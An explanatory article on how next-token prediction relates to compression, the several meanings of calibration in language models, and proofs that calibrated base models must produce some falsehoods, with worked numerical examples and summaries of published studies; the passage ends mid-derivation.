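# Next-token prediction, compression and calibrated truthfulness in language models

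## The prediction loss, compression and what truthfulness means here

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris", a little on "a" or "the", and almost none on "seventeen". Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole sentence or book. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models that their developers first train to predict a very large body of text, called the corpus.

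Chatbots also produce falsehoods, often fluently and with no sign of doubt. Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a model a hallucination. Whether prediction itself causes hallucinations depends on what the training measures.

### The loss and the length of a file

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so as to lower one quantity: the cross-entropy loss, or log loss. For a text of n tokens it is

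$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\left(\log_2 p_1 + \log_2 p_2 + \cdots + \log_2 p_n\right)$$

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability that it gave to the second after reading the first, and so on to the end. At each position, take the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, take minus its logarithm, and average over the text. A token to which the model gave probability 1/2 costs one bit, and one at 1/1024 costs ten. (Training software usually takes natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.)

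Suppose a text begins "She was" and continues "born in early spring", and a model gives those four tokens the probabilities 1/4, 1/2, 1/16 and 1/2. The losses are 2, 1, 4 and 1 bits, for a total of 8 bits and an average of 2 bits per token.

Those four words also take up about eight bits in a compressed file. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), the founding paper of information theory, explains why. It considers a source that emits the letter A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. If A is written as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, the number of bits for each letter is exactly minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. A long message then averages 1.75 bits per letter, compared with 2 for a code that uses the same number of bits for every letter. Shannon proved that no code can achieve a lower average than 1.75 for this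 source.

Probabilities are rarely exact powers of two, and arithmetic coding can handle those that aren't. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the actual token's piece, then divides that piece in the same way for the following token, and so on. At the end, it writes a binary number that lies inside the last piece. The smaller that piece is, the more digits this takes.

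In the example, the last piece has a width of 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/16 × 1/2 = 1/256, and identifying it takes about 8 bits. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Ranking LLMs by compression* that the number of bits in the file equals the summed log loss, because the final width is the product of the token probabilities and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. One can therefore calculate the compressed size of a text from the log loss without compressing the text.

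Whoever unpacks the file needs the same model in order to divide the interval in the same way. Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) also describes this arrangement, with a person in place of the model. In one experiment, someone guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and got 89 of 129 characters right. If a dash replaces each correctly guessed character, leaving only the letters the guesser missed, an identical twin who would make the same guesses could rebuild the whole passage. From experiments like this, Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter once the reader knows the preceding hundred letters, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely.

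Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) give the modern statement of the link between prediction and compression in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. They point out that the expected file length under arithmetic coding is the same expression that developers already minimise when they train a language model, so training a predictor and training a compressor are the same activity. In their tests, Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. However, Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, and the 8.3% figure leaves out the model itself. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so sending it along with the file would mean sending about 140 times the original. Any compressor also defines a predictor, because a continuation that adds few bits to the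 file counts as probable. Delétang and colleagues used gzip this way to complete pictures, with noisier results than Chinchilla's.

Perplexity expresses the same loss on a different scale, as 2 raised to the power L. A loss of 2 bits per token is a perplexity of 4, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it faced four equally likely tokens. Perplexities per token are comparable only between models that share a vocabulary, because longer tokens divide the same text into fewer pieces, each harder to predict. The total bits for the same text are comparable even when the vocabularies differ.

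### What the loss leaves out

The prediction loss depends only on the model's probabilities and the token that came next in the corpus, so it has no term for truth. Shannon deliberately set the meaning of messages aside from the start as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", which was to reproduce a message at the receiving end, and a compressor has to reproduce a false sentence as exactly as a true one.

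Ilse Varga, an invented surveyor, was born on 12 October, but the only web page that mentions her birthday misprints it as 3 July. If each date is a single token and leap years are ignored, a model that puts 90% probability on 3 July has a loss of 0.15 bits on that token when training reaches the page. A model that puts 90% on 12 October and spreads the rest evenly over the other 364 dates has a loss of 11.8 bits.

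Admitting ignorance also increases the loss. A model with no information about Varga has a loss of 8.5 bits on the date if it spreads its probability evenly over the year. If it puts 99% on "I don't know" and spreads only the last 1% over the dates, its loss is 15.2 bits, because pages that begin "Ilse Varga was born on" go on to give a date. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that always outputting "I don't know" avoids errors but fails at the basic task of matching the distribution of text.

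A predictor minimizes this loss by matching the corpus. Guo and colleagues split the expected loss into the entropy of the text, which no model can remove, and the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, which training narrows. When the gap is zero, the model gives every continuation, including erroneous ones, the probability it has in the source of the text. Whether that makes the model "calibrated" depends on which sense of the word is meant. True statements may still be easier to predict if they recur more often or fit together better than false ones, but that would be a fact about the corpus, and the formula does not guarantee it.

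### How probabilities become text

An even spread of probability over 365 dates is a fair record of ignorance. A falsehood appears only when software picks one of the dates and prints it.

A decoding algorithm uses the model's probabilities to choose each token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to its probability. Temperature scaling sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw by raising each to some power and rescaling them to sum to 1. For instance, squaring and rescaling 60%, 30% and 10% gives roughly 78%, 20% and 2%.

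In *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, Trauger and Tewari (2025) found that the right decoding method for a perfect next-token predictor depends on the purpose. Random sampling reproduces the distribution of real text. Finding the single best answer calls for a deterministic rule, because sampling sometimes draws a worse one. Even greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, can miss the most likely sequence, because that sequence may not begin with the most likely first token. They also proved that no fast method is optimal for every distribution.

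The choice between sampling and greedy decoding can matter a great deal for Varga's birthday. If a model puts 60% on the correct date, 12 October, sampling produces a false date 40% of the time and greedy decoding never does. If the model's probabilities are nearly even over the year, greedy decoding always produces whichever date is slightly more probable, and that consistency may look like knowledge.

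### From base model to assistant

A base model is trained only on prediction, and it continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Given "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on…", it is likely to supply a date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use this case to distinguish two kinds of error. After training on ideal text, a base model should spell correctly, but it may still make up the birthday if the corpus did not contain it.

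Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn a base model into an assistant. In one widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and a second model learns to predict which they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. This favours true responses to the extent that the raters can recognise truth and care about it. Kalai and colleagues cite RLHF among several techniques that have reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

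Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with an automatic check. For example, a program compares the model's final answer to a math problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. This makes correctness part of the objective, but only for questions whose answers a machine can check. Developers decide what reward the model gets for declining to answer.

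Either method changes what the model's probabilities represent. A base model's probabilities estimate how text continues, while an assistant's come partly from training that rewards high scores, which doesn't require them to match the frequencies of any body of text.

### Four answers to one question

"Truthful", "honest" and "accurate" mean different things here, although the first two are near synonyms in ordinary speech and benchmark reports often use the third alongside them. To see the differences, suppose someone asks an assistant for Varga's birthday and we can see the probabilities behind the reply.

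| Reply | Probabilities behind it | Accurate | Truthful | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12 October" | 90% on 12 October | yes | yes | yes |
| "12 October" | even over the year | yes | yes, by luck | no |
| "3 July" | 90% on 3 July | no | no | yes |
| "I don't know" | even over the year | no | asserts nothing false | yes |

Truthfulness means saying what is true. Honesty means saying what one's own internal state treats as true, whether or not it is. A model that repeats a misprint it absorbed in training is therefore honest but wrong. A model that flatly states a date to which it assigns one chance in 365 is dishonest, even if the date happens to be correct. Abstention means declining to answer. It can be dishonest too, because "I don't know" would misreport the internal state of a model that assigns 90% probability to 12 October.

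Benchmarks usually define accuracy as the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so an abstention counts the same as a false answer. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. But o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

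Honesty is the hardest of these to test because it requires finding out the model's internal state, but repeating a question can give a clue. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. If the model had given one date a 90% probability, and the app had sampled replies in proportion to the model's probabilities, three different dates would have appeared less than 3% of the time. So the model was very probably guessing, despite the instruction.

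### Where the fault could lie

When an assistant invents a birthday, any of the stages described above could have contributed. The objective may be one cause, since it rewards likely text whether or not the text is true. Kalai and colleagues argue that it produces some falsehood even when the corpus contains none, and they prove lower bounds on how much, though they grant that a perfect predictor trained on unlimited error-free text would produce none. The corpus may also be at fault, because it contains misprints, myths and contradictions. A model of limited size cannot store every date in its training text. Decoding can turn a calibrated spread of probabilities into one confident date, and post-training can make a model guess where it might have abstained, or express more confidence than its probabilities warrant.

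The remedy depends on the cause. Cleaner text would help if the main problem were the data, and a larger model would help if it were storage. If the base model's probabilities were sound and later training had kept them so, it would be enough for the decoder to print "I don't know" whenever no answer had a high probability. If the problem were the training objective, developers could do all of this and still have a model trained towards some falsehood. The question would then be how much falsehood, and on which kinds of fact.

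## What log loss rewards: three meanings of calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Researchers call language models "calibrated" in at least three senses, depending on what they check in this way.

A model has distributional calibration if it generates each kind of text, true or false, about as often as that kind occurs in the source of its training text. If 4% of the recipes in that source are for soup, about 4% of the recipes that the model writes should be for soup.

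Confidence calibration means that the probabilities a model gives its answers match how often those answers are right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right.

Stated confidence is what a model writes about its own certainty, such as "I'm 70% sure". It is calibrated if answers given with those words are right about 70% of the time, whatever probabilities the model computed. Chatbot users usually see only stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that stated confidence and token probabilities are not interchangeable, since a model can be well calibrated on either one and badly calibrated on the other.

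A model can be calibrated in one of these senses but not the others. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learn from the prompt that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. They correctly answer 70% when asked for the chance of heads, but when asked to flip the coin, they give "heads" and "tails" probabilities that don't match that figure. Suppose a model gives "heads" a probability of 95%. Its stated confidence is still right, but its simulated flips contain too many heads, and its 95% is overconfident as a forecast of the real coin.

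### Measuring the error

The usual measure of confidence calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into M bins of similar confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

Here N is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. One bin has 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.9, and 45 of them (75%) are right. The other has 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.6, and 24 of them (60%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is (60/100) × 0.15 + (40/100) × 0 = 0.09.

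ECE depends on where the researcher draws the bins, and overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. A model can also get a perfect ECE of zero without distinguishing good answers from bad, for example by giving every answer a confidence of 0.7 and being right 70% of the time. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that this can happen by accident when a model's confidence collapses into a narrow range near its accuracy. The ECE is then low, but the confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust.

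Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The model that always gives 0.7 scores 0.5, which is chance level. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier work concentrated on discrimination and neglected calibration, and that neither is sufficient alone.

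### Why 0.7 costs less than 0.95

Log loss favours accurate probabilities. Suppose an answer is right 70% of the time and a model gives it probability q. The average loss in bits is

$$S(q) = -0.7\log_2 q - 0.3\log_2(1-q)$$

At q = 0.7, the loss is 0.51 bits for a right answer and 1.74 for a wrong one, for an average of 0.88. At q = 0.95, the loss for a right answer falls to 0.07 bits, but the loss for a wrong one rises to 4.32, and the average rises to 1.35. Too much caution also raises the average, to exactly 1 bit at q = 0.5.

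To see that 0.7 is the best value, take the slope of S. Apart from a constant factor, it is

$$-\frac{0.7}{q} + \frac{0.3}{1-q}$$

which is negative below q = 0.7, zero at 0.7 and positive above it. The same holds with any true probability in place of 0.7. A loss that has its only minimum at the true probability is called a strictly proper scoring rule. Not every reasonable-looking score qualifies. If the penalty were the plain distance between q and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the average would be 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. That score would favour complete certainty in an answer that is wrong three times in ten.

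The calculation applies to the probabilities that the model computes. We can infer little from it about the confidence the model states in words, because in training "I'm 90% sure" is just more text to predict. Log loss favours a model that produces the phrase as often as people write it in similar places, even if those people are overconfident.

### The easy reduction in loss

A predictor that always gave the true probabilities would have the lowest possible loss, and it would be calibrated. Real models don't reach that loss, and one that reaches the lowest loss it can within its limits may still be badly calibrated.

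*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with logistic regression, a simple method that fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no data. Half the cases are "no", spread evenly between −3 and 1 on a line, and half are "yes", spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true chance of "yes" is 0% below −1, 50% from −1 to 1, and 100% above 1. An S-curve cannot jump like that, so the best-fitting one rises steadily through the middle and gives about 80% just below 1, where the true chance is 50%. A constant forecast of 50% would be perfectly calibrated here, but its loss is higher than the curve's.

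A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when its average log loss can't be lowered by a table that replaces each probability it produces with another, regardless of the question. If the model's 95% answers are right 70% of the time, replacing 0.95 with 0.7 saves an average of 0.47 bits on each of them. If they are right 95% of the time, no replacement for 0.95 lowers the loss, because log loss is strictly proper. Błasiok and colleagues prove this equivalence for every strictly proper loss and call the condition local optimality. A model can meet it while its loss is far above the minimum.

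A neural network may be unable to imitate a very jagged table, so they also prove a version for smooth corrections. Let g be the most that any smooth correction of limited size can save, in natural-log units, and let ε be a smoothed measure of calibration error. For cross-entropy loss,

$$2\varepsilon^2 \le g \le 4\varepsilon$$

If no smooth correction reduces the loss by more than 0.01 nats (0.014 bits) per prediction, the calibration error ε is at most about 0.07. Because the bound depends on ε squared, correcting a visible calibration error may reduce the loss very little.

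The theorem covers yes-or-no predictions, and it doesn't prove that training finds the corrections. Błasiok and colleagues give mostly informal reasons to expect that it does. A smooth correction amounts to a few extra layers in the network, and developers who could reduce the loss with so little effort would presumably have done it. Błasiok and colleagues also speculate that ordinary training might find such a simple change by itself. They do prove calibration for an idealised procedure that finds the best possible trade-off between loss and model complexity.

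Their argument also fits the poor calibration of many older image classifiers. Developers fitted these classifiers almost perfectly to small datasets, so low loss on the training images did not mean low loss on new ones. Language models often go through their enormous training corpora only once, so their loss on the training text is close to their loss on new text, and an easy way to reduce the first also reduces the second.

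### From tokens to answers

In a multiple-choice test the next token can be the whole answer, and OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier found large base models well calibrated on such tests. Most answers are longer and can be worded in several ways. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and the probability of any one of these strings is not the model's confidence that the answer is Paris.

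The Apple study *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured a model's confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. The answers were sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The model's semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Paris", its confidence in Paris is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with 70% confidence, the largest group is right about 70% of the time.

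Training does not use these groups explicitly, so it is surprising that a base model should be calibrated on them. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation that extends the repair argument. Suppose that on some set of questions a model's leading answer has 70% confidence but only 60% accuracy. The repair multiplies the probability of every wording in the leading group by 0.64, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. This reduces the confidence to 60% and lowers the log loss by about 0.03 bits per question.

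However, the model writes one token at a time, so it has to make the adjustment as it goes. Nakkiran and colleagues work out how much to adjust each token's probability. In the example, each possible next token has its probability multiplied by 1 − 0.36g, where g is the chance that the answer will end up in the leading group if that token comes next. As a first token, "Paris" has a g of about 1, so its factor is about 0.64. "Rome" has a g of about 0, so its factor is about 1. "It's" could lead to either city, and if its g is 0.7, its factor is about 0.75.

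To make this adjustment at the first token, the model must be able to predict what its own answer will probably mean, whether or not that answer is right, before it has chosen the wording. This seems easy enough when the answer is a capital city, but it may be impossible for a long calculation, because the model needs the intermediate steps to reach its answer.

Only parts of this argument have been proved. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any way of grouping answers, a model has perfect confidence calibration exactly when no repair of this kind lowers its loss. They also prove that a small circuit can carry out the repair given the values of g. The repaired model is therefore simple to represent, but training may still fail to learn it. The remaining step is the conjecture that training a base model leaves no easily learned improvement unused on any set of test questions, even though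 the model wasn't trained on that set alone. This conjecture needs experimental support, because the 0.03 bits saved in the example are small next to the many other improvements a model could make.

### What Apple measured

Nakkiran and colleagues derived three predictions. Base models that answer directly should be semantically calibrated. Reinforcement learning and similar post-training can break calibration, because those methods do not minimise log loss. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, can also break it, because the model can no longer predict its answer before it starts reasoning.

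They tested base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K (school word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (facts that its makers selected to be hard for OpenAI's models). Each prompt contained five worked examples and asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, a chain of thought. Another language model extracted the core answer from full-sentence responses and, for TriviaQA and SimpleQA, also judged which answers meant the same thing. They ran more than 650 experiments in all.

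Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, and whether the answer was a phrase or a sentence made little difference. The results for the Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2 show the size of the effect, measured with a smoothed form of ECE. The two numbers in each cell are for the two direct styles.

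| Qwen3 size | Base, direct answer | Base, chain of thought | Post-trained, direct answer | Post-trained, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.018, 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941, 0.490 | 0.099 |
| 8 billion | 0.017, 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947, 0.507 | 0.126 |
| 14 billion | 0.030, 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951, 0.504 | 0.154 |

The errors near 0.95 may come partly from a format that doesn't suit the models. An error that high is possible only if a model is almost certain and almost always wrong, yet these models can solve many such problems when they reason first. Even without those values, the general pattern holds: many post-trained models across the families were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.

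Comparing versions of Mistral-7B helps to separate the effects of different kinds of post-training. Developers trained the base model further on example conversations, still with log loss. They then trained the resulting model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The base model and the version trained only on examples were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was much worse. We would expect this if log loss is responsible for the calibration, though the comparison covers only one lineage.

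Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to output the model's distribution of final answers to a GSM8K question without reasoning first. The models were badly calibrated where the add-on did badly, which was in the chain-of-thought cases and when the smallest model answered in sentences. The test supports the explanation, but with only 15 data points from one model family and one dataset, it can't rule out that some other difference between direct answers and reasoning caused the pattern.

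Chain of thought made base models underconfident. On GSM8K their most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a weak plurality. Suppose each attempt reaches the right answer 60% of the time and the wrong answers are spread over many numbers. Over 50 attempts, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common one, but the model's confidence in it will be only about 60%. This miscalibration is fairly harmless for anyone who uses the most common answer.

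### Mathematics and long reasoning

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report much larger errors on mathematics, and in the opposite direction, mainly from overconfidence. Qwen3-8B, listed as "base", had an ECE of 0.075 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but 0.461 on the 2024 AIME, a harder American competition. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also listed as "base", had ECEs of 0.481 and 0.710 on the same two tests.

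This does not contradict the Apple results, because "base" in this study means the model before the reinforcement learning that Ma and colleagues then applied. Both models had already been through post-training, as the name "Instruct" shows for Llama. Qwen3-8B is the post-trained model in the 8-billion row above, and its pretrained-only version is the one with errors of 0.017 and 0.031. The figures are therefore evidence about assistants and do not count against the claim about base models.

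The two studies also measured different kinds of confidence. Ma and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, which gives the probability of that exact text, including the reasoning. This measure splits probability between correct solutions that are worded differently, whereas grouping by meaning would add their probabilities together. When Ma and colleagues instead asked Qwen3-8B to state its confidence as a number, the ECE was higher still, at 0.115 on MATH-500 and 0.534 on AIME.

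Long reasoning is unlikely to explain the overconfidence, since it made base models underconfident in Apple's chain-of-thought results. The difference between the two tests suggests that the cause is problem difficulty. Qwen3-8B got 84.7% of MATH-500 right and 27.5% of AIME, and if a model's confidence falls much less than its accuracy as problems get harder, its ECE will be low on the easy test and much higher on the hard one.

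Müller and colleagues found that models' confidence can remain well calibrated after long reasoning. They tested instruction-tuned and reasoning models on seven datasets, mostly in science and mathematics. Average response length varied by dataset, up to about 2,400 tokens. They sampled ten responses to each prompt and measured confidence by how often the final answers agreed. This measure was well calibrated, but stated confidence and scores based on token probabilities were not. The result is evidence against a general rule that reasoning makes models poorly calibrated.

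This conflicts less with the Apple results than it seems to. In the multiple-choice sets, Müller and colleagues had the model judge each option separately as correct or incorrect, so wrong answers could not spread across many alternatives and leave the correct answer with a small plurality. Their summary statistic, a correlation between confidence and accuracy, is high whenever accuracy rises steadily with confidence, even if the model is underconfident throughout. They also left base models out of this part of the study because those models did not follow the task well enough.

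Some evidence suggests that models can be poorly calibrated even without reasoning. Müller and colleagues ran another experiment, this time including base models, that used the probability of a single answer letter. Across the models, ECE was clearly higher on multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and on GPQA, a set of expert science questions, than on the more factual MMLU. Long reasoning can't explain this for base models, because they had to pick a letter immediately. Arithmetic posed as multiple choice may resemble the corpus less than the open questions Apple used do. The finding that base models are calibrated on mathematics is therefore best supported for open questions with direct answers.

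### Calibrated to what?

Even on ordinary text, the match between a model and its source has limits. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) compares the uncertainty of an older recurrent network and GPT-2 early and late in the text they generate. If a model reproduced its source faithfully, its average uncertainty about the next word would stay level, but in both models it drifted upward. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports the same drift in newer models, while their log loss on human text stays flat or falls slightly. On Wikipedia articles and stories, the drift was about as fast in larger models as in smaller ones. A likely reason for the drift is that errors build up as a model continues from its own slightly wrong text. Low loss on human text therefore doesn't guarantee distributional calibration in long outputs, even if short answers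 are well calibrated.

If 30% of the texts on some question repeat a myth and 70% give the truth, a model perfectly calibrated to the text gives the myth a probability of 30%. A model that gave the truth a higher probability would have a higher loss, as with Ilse Varga's misprinted birthday.

A model calibrated to the text doesn't necessarily have confidence calibration. Across many questions like this one, the model's 70% answers are underconfident if the majority is always right, and always wrong if the majority always repeats the myth. The 70% is calibrated to the truth only if, among questions on which 70% of texts agree, the majority is right 70% of the time. That depends on how well agreement among writers tracks the facts, and log loss does nothing to bring it about.

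Nakkiran and colleagues build this condition into their theory by assuming that the reference answers come from the same distribution as the training text. They would expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a test made up of common misconceptions. A model that is well calibrated on trivia may therefore still be poorly calibrated on popular myths.

Calibration also depends on which questions are asked. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to every answer in a test that is half chemistry and half history, and gets 90% of the chemistry and 50% of the history right. It is perfectly calibrated on the test as a whole, but underconfident in chemistry and overconfident in history. Choosing only questions that a model gets wrong will likewise make it look overconfident. SimpleQA's makers chose its questions partly because they were hard for other models, so it is impressive that the Apple base models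 stayed calibrated on it.

Calibration also doesn't require knowledge. On yes-or-no questions where half the answers are "yes", a model that always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that gives 90% to its answers and gets 90% of them right. The first has a log loss of 1 bit per question and the second 0.47, so training rewards knowledge as well as calibration. But where the corpus contains nothing to learn, training can reward only calibration. For example, a model that spreads its probability for Varga's birthday evenly over the year is perfectly calibrated, although a date sampled from it will almost always be false.

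## The proof that calibrated base models produce falsehoods

The corpus doesn't include Ilse Varga's birthday, so a calibrated model almost always gives a false date for it. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, extended this observation to whole corpora. They proved that if a base model has distributional calibration, falsehoods make up at least a certain share of what it generates. Counting the facts that appear only once in the corpus gives an estimate of this minimum share.

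### Facts without a pattern

The proof is about facts that a model cannot infer from a rule. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. Someone who has not read about that lunch cannot work out whether the sentence is true, however much else they have read. The theorem gives no reason to expect errors on facts such as 17 < 252395, where a model can learn the rule and apply it to numbers it has never seen.

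The setting otherwise makes it easier for the model to be truthful. Every document in the corpus is true and contains at most one fact. The documents are drawn independently at random from a source that never changes, and the model writes without a prompt. False statements greatly outnumber true ones, since Wilkins ate only a tiny fraction of the lunches she could have eaten. The last assumption, which Kalai and Vempala call regularity, defines "no pattern" precisely to mean that, given the corpus, every statement missing from it is equally likely to be true.

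The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the source will state a fact that the corpus lacks. Nobody can observe it directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus, divided by the number of documents. If one document is removed at random, the remaining documents lack its fact exactly when that fact appeared only once. The share of documents whose fact appears only once is therefore a good estimate of how often a new document would state a new fact.

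This share is the singleton rate. If a corpus has ten birthday notices, eight about Einstein and one each about two other people, the rate is 2/10, because the denominator is the ten notices and not the three people. The estimated chance that the next notice is about someone new is therefore 20%.

For a corpus of n documents, Kalai and Vempala show that with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

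Miscalibration here means a failure of distributional calibration. Suppose a model generates each of 1,000 lunch reports with probability 1/5,000, for a total of 20%. It is calibrated on that group if the reports together make up 20% of the source, even if only three are true and those three account for the whole 20%. Then, on average, 997 out of every 1,000 reports it generates from the group are false.

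The proof relies on the missing mass, the probability that the source's next statement is absent from the training data. A calibrated model has to generate unseen statements at about this rate. It can't distinguish the few true ones from the many false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

No proof could raise the lower bound on the hallucination rate much, because Kalai and Vempala describe a crude learner that is almost perfectly calibrated and whose hallucination rate is never above the singleton rate. It memorises the corpus, generates something new at a rate equal to the singleton rate, and picks each new statement with equal probability from everything it hasn't seen.

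The bound is much less useful for birthdays than for lunches. There are only 364 false birthdays for each true one, so the third term is about 300/364, or 82%, and the bound is above zero only if the singleton rate is higher than that.

### From generating text to judging it

In their 2026 *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues prove a version that applies to birthdays and allows for prompts and "I don't know" answers. They prove it by comparing generation with a yes-or-no task they call "Is it valid?"

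Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| for their sizes. A judge sees one text at a time. Half the time it is a valid text drawn from the source, and half the time it is an error picked evenly from E. Any language model can serve as the judge without further training, by accepting a text when it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. Write err_iiv for the share of texts that this judge gets wrong, and err for the share of errors in what the model generates. Theorem 1 states that

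$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If T is the set of texts that the judge accepts, δ is the difference between how often the model generates texts in T and how often they occur in the source.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the judge's only mistakes are the errors it accepts. Each of these makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, because errors are half the test and all equally likely. The model generates each one with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test. The model's error rate above the threshold is therefore at least double the judge's.

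Below the threshold, the judge's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. Valid texts also make up half the test, so doubling this part of err_iiv gives the share of the source below the threshold. The share of the model's output below the threshold differs from this by δ. Very little of that output is valid, because it contains at most |V| valid texts, each with probability at most 1/|E|. The rest is false, and adding it to the false output above the threshold gives the theorem.

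Suppose the source always gives Varga's birthday but the corpus happens not to include it. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes err_iiv 1/2. No text is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

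Theorem 2 extends this to prompts. It averages the errors over questions and replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

Anything that makes judging hard, not only missing facts, also causes errors in generation. For questions with exactly one valid answer among C choices, Theorem 4 states, without a calibration term, that err is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest error rate that any judge built from the same type of model can reach. Kalai and colleagues apply it to trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it gives "her mind" the same probability both times. If the two prompts are equally common and "her mind" and "his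 mind" are the only possible endings, the model is wrong half the time, however much text it was trained on.

### Why prediction keeps δ small

Theorem 1 holds for any model, including one that always answers "I don't know". That model makes no errors, and its δ is large. The argument therefore needs a reason to expect ordinary training to make δ small.

Kalai and colleagues give a short one. Multiply the probability of every text in T by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. With L for the log loss in natural units, p for the source and p̂ for the model,

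$$\left.\frac{dL}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = \hat{p}(T) - p(T)$$

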